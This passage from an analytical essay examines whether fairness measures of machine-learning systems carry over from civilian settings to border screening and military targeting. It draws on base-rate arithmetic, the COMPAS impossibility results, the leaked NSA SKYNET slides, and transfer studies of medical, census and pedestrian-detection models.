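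The label-shift bound overestimated how much the parity gap changed over time, but it had the right order of magnitude. The parity bound for moves between states was useful only at some cut-offs. These were easy tests, because the questionnaire, the country and the meaning of the answer stayed the same, and the researchers already had the new data when they calculated the bounds.

### When equal performance misleads

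A gap in performance between groups, which the discussion so far has treated as the thing to forecast, can arise even when nothing is wrong with the model. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that even the best possible predictor will generally perform differently for groups whose data differ. Suppose everyone in one group has either a 5% or a 95% chance of falling ill, and everyone in another has a 50% chance. A model that knows each person's exact risk will correctly predict who falls ill 95% of the time in the first group and 50% of the time in the second, and further training can't close that gap.

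The analysis covers six ways in which groups can differ, and optimal prediction does not guarantee equal performance in any of them. It yields equal error rates only when the groups differ in their base rates alone and the model ignores group membership.

Their remedy is to compare the groups under the same conditions. For example, a detector might miss 5% of everyone by day and 20% of everyone at night. If one group travels at night 10% of the time and the other 60%, the detector misses 6.5% of the first group and 14% of the second. The gap disappears if the evaluator reweights the images so that both groups have the same share of night travel. The detector still misses more of the second group in practice, and better night vision would help that group most. The unweighted gap would vanish where both groups travel at night equally often, and reverse where the first group does so more often.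 A gap caused by the way the camera handles dark skin would persist in both places. Two civilian tests can therefore show the same gap but support quite different forecasts.

Pfohl and colleagues applied the reweighting to two prediction tasks on US census data, with people grouped by race and ethnicity. Differences in the recorded inputs explained much of the difference in performance between groups when the model predicted income. They generally did not when it predicted enrolment in public health insurance, and knowing a person's group improved those predictions for nearly every group. The researchers acknowledge that if a model performs poorly because it learned too little about one group's typical inputs, the reweighted comparison can make that fault look like a harmless difference in the mix of inputs.

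Equal performance can also hide a fault, as it did in the hospital software that predicted costs instead of illness. Pfohl and colleagues show that when the data are not a fair sample of the people the system will be used on, comparisons between groups may be invalid unless the evaluator can state how the people in the data were selected. Border agencies face this problem because they mostly learn the truth about travellers whom officers chose to search.

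### Auditing for the worst case

A fairness audit usually reports the gap in one sample. *From Fragile to Certified* (Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi, 2025) proposes an audit that reports the largest gap in any dataset close to that sample. Closeness is measured by the Wasserstein distance, roughly the least total movement of records needed to turn one dataset into the other. The auditor picks a distance δ and a tolerance ε, and the model passes if no dataset within δ of the sample produces a gap above ε.

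To find the worst case, the auditor calculates how far each record is from the point where the model's decision would flip. An algorithm then moves the records that widen the gap most for the distance moved, up to the total movement allowed. Small groups are hard to certify because flipping the decisions for a few people changes the group's rate a lot. A rough version of the condition divides the share of all records near the flipping point by the smaller group's share of the data, then adds the result to the measured gap. If 1% of records are near that point, this adds 5 points for a group that makes up 20% of the data and 50 points for one that makes up 2%.

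Ehyaei and colleagues showed why ordinary fairness audits need a safety margin. Across eight datasets, they repeatedly drew 1,000 records and recalculated standard fairness measures, which varied a lot from draw to draw even when the underlying data had not shifted. On home-equity loan data, their worst-case estimate usually exceeded the true gap, as a safety margin should.

The certificate covers fewer cases than "worst case" suggests. It holds only if nobody's group or true label changes, so base rates stay fixed and it does not cover label shift. It also relies on the recorded labels being correct, so the hospital software could have passed with medical cost as its label. The auditor has to choose δ before seeing the new setting. Old records from similar hospitals might suggest a sensible value for a new hospital, but it is hard to see what evidence could suggest one for a war that has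 not yet happened.

Other kinds of audit have received less of this scrutiny. *A Geometric Theory of Robust Fairness Audits* (2026) examines audits that compare each person's treatment with that of the most similar people in the data. Small changes in the inputs can change which people count as most similar, and so change the audit's result, even if the model's decisions are sound.

### Which assumptions fit a border or a battlefield

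Label shift is most plausible at passport control. If a change in visa rules brings more people with forged papers to the same desks, and they buy from the same forgers, last month's error rates should hold for each group. Label shift is less plausible when a system moves from a bank to a border. The cameras and lighting differ, and a forgery good enough to open an account may not get someone through a border gate, so people who try the gate will bring better ones. The inputs for people with forged papers then differ from those at the bank, and the theorem no longer applies.

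The kind of shift to expect also depends on the type of data. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular $Y|X$-Shifts* (2024) notes that covariate shift is common in computer vision, because people label images consistently. In tabular data, the relationship between inputs and outcome often changes, because the records leave out variables that matter. A border system that scores travellers on their itineraries and past visits uses tabular data. A ticket through a neighbouring country may be a sign of smuggling one year and of escape from a war the next, and the booking records could be identical.

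Targeting software often works on images, and this makes the case easier when the task is finding people. A person in a drone picture is a person in any country, so a test that covered enough kinds of light, terrain and clothing could give some evidence of how well the software would find people in a new place. Identifying fighters is different because the picture doesn't show whether a person is a fighter, and someone carrying a rifle could be taking part in an ambush or attending a wedding.

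In practice these changes happen together. A force that moves a detection system from a coast to a mountain range may fit a new sensor, look at people in different clothes, and face a population with far fewer fighters. Each mathematical guarantee covers only some of these changes. Equalized odds still holds when the base rate changes if the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. The worst-case audit allows that distribution to change a little if the base rate stays the same, and the stability guarantee covers only changes in the mix of groups. An evaluator cannot add up the separate bounds to cover the combined change. Chen and colleagues say that adding them does not work for a covariate shift combined with a label shift unless the evaluator also knows the data after the first shift and before the second.

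Opponents who adapt make fairness harder to guarantee. Chen and colleagues model people who respond to a system, such as loan applicants just below the cut-off who try to raise their scores. In their model, scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and an applicant can raise a score by at most a fixed budget. With a cut-off of 0.5 and a budget of 0.3 in both groups, the parity gap can grow by at most 10 points. This bound depends on the assumption that a higher score still means what it meant before. That can hold for loans, because applicants who raise their scores may become better borrowers. But a fighter who dresses as a farmer is still a fighter, and because this deception changes what the input means, the bound doesn't apply.

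Fighters who disguise themselves as farmers do not directly harm farmers as long as the model stays fixed, because the disguise only raises the miss rate for fighters. Farmers are harmed if commanders respond by lowering the cut-off. The most new false alarms then fall on the civilians the fighters chose to imitate, and a civilian fairness test cannot predict that choice.

Monitoring a system's inputs after deployment can reveal a change in their distribution. It can't reveal that the same inputs now call for different predictions if their distribution stays the same. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, built a monitor for models that classify rows of a table. It tests how easily the model can be pushed into contradicting its own predictions on new data while it stays accurate on old, labelled examples. The monitor did well on many harmful changes in the inputs.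 Nguyen and colleagues also prove that, with its settings fixed in advance, it will seldom raise an alarm while new inputs follow the same distribution as the old ones. They present this as a limit on false alarms, but it also means the monitor will seldom raise an alarm when only the correct predictions for those inputs have changed.

The hunting season would at least change the inputs, since more men would be carrying rifles. A monitor might raise an alarm, but the alarm would not show whether the new men were hunters or fighters. Telling them apart requires true labels from the new setting. A border agency can get some by fully inspecting a few travellers at random, whatever their scores. An armed force has no equally simple check, because deciding whether a distant man with a rifle is a fighter is the task it wanted the software to do.

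## What happens when the people sought are rare

Inspecting a few travellers at random works badly when almost nobody has the trait being sought. If 1 traveller in 10,000 carries a forged passport, an agency that fully inspects 1,000 travellers at random has about a 90% chance of finding no forgeries. Many coercive systems have this problem, but lenders rarely do, because enough borrowers default for them to learn from. Rarity also changes how much a gap between subgroups matters.

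Bayes' rule shows how. If p is the base rate, positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of people the system flags correctly divided by the share it flags at all:

PPV = p × (1 − miss rate) / [p × (1 − miss rate) + (1 − p) × false positive rate].

Suppose a system finds 90% of true cases in both groups, but its false positive rate is 1% for group A and 2% for group B. The table shows the results of screening a million people from each group.

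| Base rate and group | True finds | False alarms | PPV | False alarms per true find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, group A | 180,000 | 8,000 | 95.7% | 0.04 |
| 20%, group B | 180,000 | 16,000 | 91.8% | 0.09 |
| 1 in 10,000, group A | 90 | 9,999 | 0.89% | 111 |
| 1 in 10,000, group B | 90 | 19,998 | 0.45% | 222 |

At a base rate of 20%, the system flags 188,000 people in group A and 196,000 in group B, a difference of 4%, and more than nine in ten flags are correct in either group. At 1 in 10,000, it flags 10,089 and 20,088. Innocent people in group B are twice as likely as those in group A to be flagged at either base rate, but at the lower one nearly everyone flagged is innocent, so a gap that a bank might treat as minor can decide who is harmed at a border. Yet the gap in predictive value, the share of flags that are correct, shrinks from 4 percentage points to less than half a point,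 so an auditor who looked only at that measure would think the system had become fairer.

Differences in the miss rate, by contrast, become harder to see when true cases are rare. If the system found only 70% of true cases in group B, it would flag just 20 fewer people in a million at the lower base rate, and nobody would notice that in the totals.

Computer security teams have the same problem. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector for malicious commands that produced far more false alarms than its developers expected, a discrepancy they attributed to the base rate. Someone also has to examine each alarm. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) cites a pace of 12 alerts an hour. At that pace, the flags in the rare case would take about 840 hours to review for group A and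 1,670 for group B.

A second check helps, but it can widen the gap between groups. Suppose officers run everyone flagged through a second system that has the same error rates as the first but makes unrelated mistakes. Predictive value rises to 45% in group A but only 17% in group B, because innocent people in group B are now four times as likely as those in group A to be flagged by both systems. If both systems make the same mistakes, perhaps because they rely on the same photograph, the second check removes few false alarms in either group.

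Developers can also try to lower the false positive rate, but at a base rate of 1 in 10,000 it would have to fall to about 0.009% for half the flags to be right. At rates this low, a gap between groups is hard to detect. If the rate were 0.009% in group A and twice that in group B, a test on 10,000 innocent people from each group would produce about one false alarm in A and two in B, a difference that could easily be chance. A civilian audit of that size would miss the gap, but in a search of millions of people, such as those in a large face database, the gap would still double the number of innocent people flagged in group B.

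### Why the measures conflict

COMPAS, a risk score for criminal defendants in the United States, set off the best-known dispute over which measure should be equal. Journalists at ProPublica found that it rated Black defendants who did not reoffend as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was right about equally often for both groups. Both findings were correct, and Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why. Rearranging Bayes' rule gives

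false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − miss rate).

In ProPublica's data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years, so the ratio of reoffenders to non-reoffenders was 1.04 for Black defendants and 0.64 for white defendants. If a score has the same predictive value and the same miss rate for both groups, its false positive rate must be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. Equalizing the false positive rates would make either the predictive value or the miss rate unequal. With yes-or-no flags, the only useful exception is a system that never flags an innocent person, because its false positive rate is zero in both groups.

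Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that express a probability. They required calibration, which means that of the people in either group who get a score of 30%, 30% have the trait. They also required that people with the trait have the same average score in both groups, and likewise people without it. Call these two averages x and y. Calibration makes a group's overall average score equal to its base rate, so

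p = p × x + (1 − p) × y, and therefore y = p/(1 − p) × (1 − x).

If x and y are the same in both groups but p differs, this can hold for both only if x is 1 and y is 0. The system then predicts perfectly, giving everyone with the trait a score of 100% and everyone else zero. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that meeting the three conditions approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The result applies equally to human judges and software.

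Chouldechova's identity depends on the ratio between the groups' base rates, so a difference of a hundredth of a percentage point can matter when the people sought are rare. Suppose the base rate in the screening example is 1 in 10,000 in group A and 2 in 10,000 in group B, and predictive value is 0.89% in both. The agency could truthfully announce that its flags are equally reliable, although innocent people in group B would be twice as likely to face a false alarm.

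Which error rate should be equal across groups depends on what happens to the people flagged. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that equal miss rates may matter most for a screening test that leads to a second look, and equal false positive rates for detention, where an error means holding someone who would not have offended. A hospital could reasonably tune a screening tool to have equal miss rates, but police who used the same method to decide whom to detain would equalize the wrong error, because false positive rates could still differ between groups.

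These proofs treat base rates as fixed. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) shows that a rule can achieve equal error rates and equal predictive value across groups if people change their behaviour in response to it. For an imperfect system, the identity implies that the rule must make the groups' base rates equal. That is easier to imagine for a well-known tax rule than for a secret search for suspicious travel.

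### Where the base rate comes from

The base rate in a calculation like this usually comes from records. For COMPAS, reoffending means a new arrest, and an intelligence agency's figure may count the people it has put on a list. Suppose the true base rate is 1 in 10,000 in both groups, but half of the people listed from group B are there by mistake. The recorded rate in group B is then 2 in 10,000. The flags again look equally reliable, but a flag in group B is right only half as often as one in group A.

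*Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions* (2022) tested the effect of false labels. When they inflated one group's recorded fraud rate, the models' false positives fell disproportionately on that group. When label errors made the recorded rates equal by chance, the models tended to look fair. Deliberately equalizing the records can also mislead. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes work by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data until the groups' base rates matched. Traditional measures then showed parity, but measurements using data from audit studies still showed a disparity of about 10%.

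Records often contain outcomes only for people whom someone selected, such as approved borrowers or searched travellers. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) calls this the selective labels problem. In an invented example, two groups of 1,000 people, A and B, pass through a checkpoint. In each group, 30 of the 100 people who look nervous carry contraband, as do 18 of the 900 who look calm. Officers search only the nervous people in group A but everyone in group B, and they don't record who looked nervous.

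| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People carrying contraband | 48 | 48 |
| People searched | 100 | 1,000 |
| Contraband found | 30 | 48 |
| Rate among people searched | 30% | 4.8% |
| Rate if everyone not searched counts as innocent | 3.0% | 4.8% |

A model trained only on the searches will rate group A as about six times as risky, and so favour the group that officers treated more harshly. Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, call this bias reversal. They prove that it occurs when officers demand less evidence before searching one group and also act on cues missing from the data. If the developer instead counts everyone not searched as innocent, the model rates group B as riskier and inherits the officers' bias. It also inherits the bias if its task is to predict whom officers will search. Knowing that officers were biased is therefore not enough to predict which group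 the software will disadvantage. (Rambachan and Roth assume that officers record honestly what they find. Planted or ignored evidence would add another bias.)

In the real police stops analysed in *Inference on High Dimensional Selective Labeling Models* (2024), police were more likely to search Black people than white people in otherwise similar circumstances, but found contraband about equally often. An equal hit rate means equal predictive value, and as with COMPAS, it can occur even when police search innocent people in one group more often. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) shows that police data alone cannot establish whether an apparent difference in drug use between groups is real or results from whom police selected.

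Some missing outcomes can be recovered. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes outcomes that exist but stay hidden from outcomes that never happen. A smuggler whom nobody searches still has the contraband, so a random search could find it. But a refused borrower has no repayment record, because there was no loan to repay. Detention creates the same problem, since nobody can observe whether a detained person would otherwise have carried out an attack.

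Rarity makes the false positive rate easier to measure. Since almost everyone screened is innocent, the rate is very close to the number of false alarms divided by the number of people screened. An agency that establishes the truth about everyone it flags can calculate this rate for each group without checking anyone else, but it still won't know its miss rate.

### SKYNET

The Intercept (2015) published slides leaked by Edward Snowden about SKYNET, a program that the US National Security Agency (NSA) used to search Pakistani phone data for al-Qaeda couriers. The slides show the error rates the NSA reported for its own system, which outsiders rarely see for intelligence programs.

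The slides, dated June 2012 and posted as The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015), describe a search of about 55 million phone identifiers ("selectors"). Analysts used 80 features to describe how each phone travelled and communicated. They had only seven known courier phones. They held out each one in turn, trained a model on the other six, and tested whether it could tell the held-out phone from 100,000 phones drawn at random, which they assumed did not belong to targets.

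The better of their two methods had a false alarm rate of 0.18% at a cut-off that missed half the couriers. The analysts then added training examples by searching intelligence reports for the word "courier" and keeping phones with "interesting" travel patterns. The false alarm rate fell to 0.008%.

Across 55 million phones, those rates would produce 99,000 and 4,400 false alarms. Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) said the larger figure may mean 99,000 mislabelled people, but one person can have several phones. The slides contain no evidence that the NSA acted on every phone above the cut-off. They also don't give the number of courier phones in Pakistan, so any calculation of predictive value requires guessing that number.

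| Assumed number of courier phones | PPV at 0.18% false alarms | PPV at 0.008% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05% | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 4.8% | 53% |

The error rates are themselves uncertain because they are based on small counts. In a test on 100,000 phones, 0.008% is eight phones. The miss rate is based on seven couriers, and if a model found four of them, a 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate would run from 18% to 90%.

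Patrick Ball, research director of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, told Ars Technica that there were very few known terrorists to train and test the model on, and that if the NSA had used the same records for both, its assessment was worthless. The slides largely resolve the concern about reusing records, since they show that the analysts held out each courier before testing. But Ball also told SC Magazine that the training data were insufficient and unrepresentative and the validation inadequate. Holding out one phone at a time does not fix those problems. All seven phones belonged to couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leadership, so finding the held-out phone would not show that the model could find couriers for anyone else.

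Error rates also depended on which innocent people's phones the analysts compared with the couriers' phones. The simpler method had error rates of 10% to 20% in early experiments. It did "much worse" when the comparison phones were the kind the NSA wanted to search, those seen in Pakistan and never outside Pakistan and Afghanistan.

The analysts judged the full search by counting how many top-scoring phones the NSA had already chosen for surveillance. They found 21 in the top 500, compared with fewer than one expected by chance, and concluded they were on the right track. The model had clearly learned something, but this test measures agreement with earlier decisions, as some hiring tests do. The added training phones also came from reports that analysts had chosen to write. If analysts had paid too much attention to some kinds of people, the model could reproduce that bias and score better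 on the test as a result.

The highest-scoring phone that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, who had interviewed Osama bin Laden. The slide labels him a member of al-Qaeda, which he denies. It also includes a watch-list number, and The Intercept infers from this that the government had listed him before SKYNET scored the phone. Reporters who travel to meet militants are an obvious source of false alarms for a system that flags courier-like behaviour. Researchers studying bias in hiring or credit would have had no reason to examine these reporters as a group.

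No public evidence shows that SKYNET's output led directly to any drone strikes, though Ars Technica suggested it might have been a basis for them. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* reports that Martin Robbins made this objection in The Guardian. It says such analysis was more likely one of several sources for analysts and commanders. A second set of slides from The Intercept supports that reading. It lists the courier models among many other tools and calls for a "human in the loop" to evaluate travel reports. Zaidan later sued the US government over his suspected place on a kill list. In 2018 a federal judge found the alleged link between SKYNET and that list to be speculation.

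Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", but he did not tie the remark to SKYNET. If SKYNET's output was one source among several, the danger to someone it wrongly flagged depended on how well people checked the flag. Just Security has raised concerns about that check, because far more effort goes into finding targets than into confirming that someone is a civilian.

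## Experiments that move models to new populations and tasks

Researchers can compare how a civilian model performs in different places, which outsiders can rarely do with a secret program such as SKYNET. They measure the gaps in performance between groups in one hospital or state, then run the same model in another and measure again. Other researchers keep the groups the same and change the task, for example from classifying faces to finding pedestrians. These changes are much smaller than a move from a bank to a battlefield, so if the gaps change unpredictably even here, forecasts about war deserve less confidence.

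### A skin model in Colombia

In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) trained a model to recognize 26 common skin conditions from photographs and basic patient information. The cases came from an online dermatology service with 17 sites in two American states. An answer counted as right if the correct condition was among the model's top three. On new cases from the same service, accuracy differed by at most 1.05 percentage points between age groups, small enough that a hospital could reasonably have called the model fair. On 1,843 cases from Colombia, the largest difference between age groups was 12.86 points. The American test set was about the same size, so a shortage of Colombian cases probably doesn't explain the larger difference.

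To find out what had changed, the researchers assumed that age and sex affect which condition a patient has, and that all three affect what the photographs look like. They then tested whether age and sex, condition, and photographs differed between the two countries, holding the earlier factors fixed at each step, and found a difference every time. The Colombian patients were older, with a median age of 44 against 40. The mix of conditions differed among patients of the same age and sex. For example, the American data had more eczema and psoriasis among women over 65. The photographs differed even among patients of the same age and sex with the same condition. For one type of skin growth in older women, a typical Colombian case included five photographs and a typical American case three.

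Schrouff and colleagues call a change in several of these things at once a compound shift. When base rates change, error rates stay the same only if the inputs within each group and class do too, and here the photographs also changed. This move met none of the standard conditions under which fairness carries over.

### Two kinds of ward in one hospital

In their second experiment, Schrouff and colleagues trained a model on patients from the general units of a single Boston hospital and tested it on 10,442 patients from the hospital's cardiac units. The model used the first 24 hours of a patient's records to predict whether they would stay in intensive care for more than three days.

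The largest accuracy gap between age groups was about 7 points in both kinds of unit, but the model did relatively badly for patients aged 45 to 64 in the general units and relatively well for them in the cardiac units. The size of the largest gap doesn't show which group fares worst, so comparing only that number would miss the change. The gap between men and women grew from 1 point to 2.7.

The researchers then tried an ordinary repair, adjusting the model's predictions so that patients of different ages had equal error rates in the general units. The accuracy gap there fell from 7 points to 0.8. In the cardiac units, the same adjustment widened the accuracy gap to 11.4 points and raised the gap in equalized odds from 0.05 to 0.16.

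This kind of correction changes the predictions for each age group by an amount learned from the original patients. It is likely to carry over if the new setting differs only in its mix of patient ages. But the cardiac patients also had different illnesses and treatments. If the model already favoured 45- to 64-year-olds in the cardiac units, a correction designed to help them would widen the gap between age groups.

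Another method keeps only inputs whose relationship to the outcome is stable between settings. In the intensive-care example, it would have left the model with no inputs. It also can't be used when how common the conditions are changes between settings, as it did in Colombia. Schrouff and colleagues recommend collecting data early from the places where a system will be used. They also warn that their tests depend on the assumed causal order and can miss a change if the sample is small.

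### Chest X-rays from three countries

Two examples could be unlucky ones. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston, varying the diagnosis, the training method and the patient characteristic for which they tried to reduce gaps. They tested the models on X-rays from elsewhere in the United States, from Alicante in Spain and from Hanoi in Vietnam. (Only one of the outside collections recorded race.)

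For each of 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient characteristic, the researchers checked whether the models with smaller gaps in Boston also had smaller gaps elsewhere. A correlation of 1 would mean that the Boston results predicted the results elsewhere perfectly, and a negative correlation would mean that models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere.

| Correlation between gaps in Boston and gaps elsewhere | Combinations |
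|---|---|
| 0.5 or higher | 8 |
| Positive but below 0.5 | 3 |
| Negative | 5 |

The correlation was 0.98 for age gaps in detecting fluid around the lungs, but −0.50 for gaps in detecting collapsed lungs when patients were grouped by sex and race. Overall accuracy was much easier to predict, since models that did well in Boston consistently did well elsewhere.

These correlations suggest that a buyer who picks the model with the smallest gap in the supplier's tests can't count on getting the smallest gap in use. They don't show how often the disadvantaged group changed. Even if every model missed more sick women than sick men at every hospital, the correlation could be negative because models with smaller gaps at one hospital tended to have larger gaps at another.

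One of their examples does follow a single gap. A model trained at Stanford to recognize healthy X-rays wrongly cleared sick women and sick men about equally often there. In Boston, that error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, which opened a gap of about 3 points. The new gap always equals the old gap plus the difference between the two groups' changes, and an audit at Stanford could measure only the old gap.

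Yang and colleagues tested how easily another program could work out a patient's age, sex or race from each model's internal representation of the X-ray. Models for which this was hardest had smaller fairness gaps at outside hospitals, on average, than models chosen for having the smallest gap in the population they were trained on. The proposed explanation is that a model can use signs of race or age as a shortcut to a diagnosis, and the shortcut fails when the population changes.

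Newer work has weakened that explanation. Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, found that the early layers of a large X-ray model contained the least information about race but produced the largest gaps between groups. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) argues that removing demographic information can itself create new bias. But its X-ray experiment trains and tests on the same altered data, so it doesn't contradict the finding about outside hospitals.

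Few medical studies could show whether fairness gaps carry over to new populations, because few measure fairness. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviewed 78 studies of AI for ultrasound scans in pregnancy. In 27 of them, researchers tested a model on data from an outside centre, and accuracy fell by a median of 6.4 points. Only 11 of the 78 studies compared groups of mothers, so at most 11 could have measured how a gap between groups changed from one hospital to another.

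### Income across the United States

Hospitals use different machines and label their images differently, which might explain much of the instability, but gaps also change between US states, where the census bureau uses the same questionnaire. For *Retiring Adult* (2021), Ding, Hardt and colleagues trained a separate model in each of several states to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, then tested it in the other 49. Each model's accuracy and parity gap by race varied substantially between states, and either could improve or get worse. A model corrected to satisfy parity in the state where it was trained could violate it in another.

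Moving a model to a later year mattered much less than moving it to another state. A national model trained on data from 2014 became slightly less accurate each year to 2018, but its parity gap hardly changed. Four uneventful years are an easy test, since a war can change a population more in a month. Still, the result gives a lender some reason to trust its own audit from a few years ago more than a recent audit from another state.

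The definition of the outcome can matter as much as the population. Researchers had long tested fairness methods by predicting who earned more than $50,000 in census data from 1994. In that data, 24% of people earned more than $50,000, but only about 12% of Black people and 11% of women did. A model could therefore be right about most people in these two groups by predicting that none of them earned that much. A standard model was 91.4% accurate for Black people and 92.7% accurate for women, against 85% overall. Yet when Ding and colleagues looked only at people who did earn more than $50,000, another model correctly identified 58.0% of the white people and 46.5% of the Black people.

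The researchers varied the cut-off between low and high income from $6,000 to about $70,000, leaving people's incomes unchanged, and found that the gaps between groups and the trade-offs in correcting them changed considerably. A border agency draws a similar line when it decides what counts as a suspicious journey, and moving that line can change the gap between groups.

### From faces to whole bodies

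Bode's post on military AI cites Gender Shades, a test of software that classifies faces. But a system that monitors an area for people must first detect that someone is there. The closest civilian task is pedestrian detection, in which a self-driving car's software draws a box around each person in a street scene. If the Gender Shades results carried over to this task, the software would do worst on dark-skinned women.

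Some evidence suggests that the original gap came from the training pictures. Ding and colleagues recount that IBM responded to the criticism by retraining its product on a more varied set of faces and reported a tenfold drop in errors on dark-skinned women. A company that trains a pedestrian detector on different pictures would therefore not necessarily end up with the same gap.

Even a small change of task, from classifying a face to finding one in a picture, makes the pattern less clear. *WIDER-FAIR* (2026) reports that earlier studies of face detection agreed that dark-skinned people were at a disadvantage. But one found that software detected women better than men, and another found the opposite. *Are Face Detection Models Biased?* (Mittal, Thakral and colleagues, 2022) found large gaps by both sex and skin tone in four detectors, but also found that factors unrelated to demography confounded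 those gaps.

In the best-known test on whole bodies, *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (2019), Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern ran eight versions of two common detectors on American street scenes in which they had labelled 387 people as light-skinned and 100 as dark-skinned. They scored the detectors by average precision, which rises when software finds more people and falls when it produces false alarms. A detection counted only if the software's box overlapped sufficiently with the true one, by 50% under a loose standard and 75% under a strict one.

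Four years later, Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues (2023) published *FACET*, a far larger test set from Meta with 50,000 people in 32,000 photographs. Reviewers rated each person's skin tone on a ten-step scale. Li and colleagues' study of eight pedestrian detectors, cited earlier for its day and night figures, also compared skin tones.

| Test | Overlap required | Measure | Lighter skin | Darker skin |
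|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and colleagues | 75% | Average precision | 67.1 | 55.9 |
| Wilson and colleagues | 50% | Average precision | 92.0 | 91.4 |
| Gustafson and colleagues, lightest and darkest tones | 75% | Share of people found | 85.0% | 80.4% |
| Gustafson and colleagues, lightest and darkest tones | 50% | Share of people found | 98.4% | 96.5% |
| Li and colleagues | 50% | Share of people found | 69.9% | 70.3% |

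Most of the disadvantage for dark-skinned people appears under the strict standard, which means the detectors usually found them but drew the box less exactly. A tight box matters if other software uses it to judge distance or to crop a picture for identification, but the loose standard better reflects whether the system detects a person at all. FACET's gap under the loose standard is only 1.9 points, but the detector missed people with the darkest skin more than twice as often as those with the lightest (3.5% versus 1.6%).

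The last row comes from the collection of street scenes that Wilson and colleagues used and labeled for skin tone. Li and colleagues found no significant gap on average, but three of their four general-purpose detectors missed light-skinned people significantly more often. An earlier version of their paper was titled "Dark-skin individuals are at more risk on the street", and a forecast based on that version would rely on the wrong finding.

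Wilson and colleagues calculated that confirming a gap of 5 points would take about 12,000 light-skinned and 4,000 dark-skinned people. The detector they tested did better on dark-skinned people at night, but the night sample included only 15 of them. The gap under the strict standard persisted by day and after the researchers removed everyone who was partly hidden, so neither darkness nor crowding seems to have caused it.

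The choice of pictures can also reverse the result. In *Fairness in Autonomous Driving*, Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake (2024) tested a newer type of detector on FACET's photographs and found that it did better on people with lighter skin. When they kept only the photographs in which everyone had the same skin tone, it did better on people with darker skin by every measure except its confidence in correct detections. They suspect that the mix of people in a scene affects how the detector distributes its bounding boxes among them.

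### Children, and women at night

The largest and most consistent gap in pedestrian detection was between age groups, which Gender Shades did not compare. Brandão (2019), in *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, tested 24 detectors, and all of them missed children more often than adults. The average difference between men and women was not significant. Most of the detectors were of an older type, for which engineers designed by hand the features the software looked for.

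Li and colleagues got the same result with deep learning detectors, which learn useful features from data. Their eight detectors missed 43.9% of children and 23.8% of adults, and the gap was significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset. They had only 591 labelled children, but such a consistent gap would be hard to explain by chance.

This is probably because children take up less of the picture. Pathiraja and colleagues tested this in a driving simulator, where they could change the pedestrian and the weather separately. In clear conditions, the detector's scores for large and small bodies differed by up to 9.5 points. The difference disappeared close to the car, where even a child fills many pixels. It also shrank in thick fog, which made everyone hard to see. Sex and skin tone had little effect, but the simulator had only one figure for each skin tone.

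The gap between men and women is harder to explain. Li and colleagues found a significant gap in only one of 16 results from two collections of European street scenes taken by day. In a collection taken at night, seven of the eight detectors missed women significantly more often than men. Clothing, distance from street lamps or the training data might be responsible, but the study doesn't separate them. Without knowing the cause, we can't predict whether the gap would appear in another country or with another camera.

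### Telling who someone is

Targeting software may also have to sort people into categories after finding them, and the group it recognizes less often can depend on the category. Gustafson and colleagues tested CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, on their photographs. It recognized gardeners 16.4 points more often if they looked male, and nurses 12.9 points more often if they looked female. On the simpler task of finding people in the same collection, a detector found 99.3% of people who looked male and 99.0% of those who looked female.

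They also tested OFA, a model that looks for the person described in a phrase. The table gives its average score across several overlap standards.

| Person to find | Looks under 25 | Looks over 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Gardener | 11.9 | 27.9 |
| Soldier | 16.3 | 1.3 |

Both rows use the same model, photographs and age groups, but the age gap reverses. There can't have been many soldiers over 65 in the photographs, so the lower right figure is rough. A plausible explanation is that the model learned what soldiers and gardeners usually look like and did worse on people who didn't fit. If so, a military system that learned the same pattern would tend to overlook old fighters and might mistake young civilians for soldiers. FACET's scores count the soldiers the model missed but not the civilians it mistook for soldiers.

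### Newer detectors and other viewpoints

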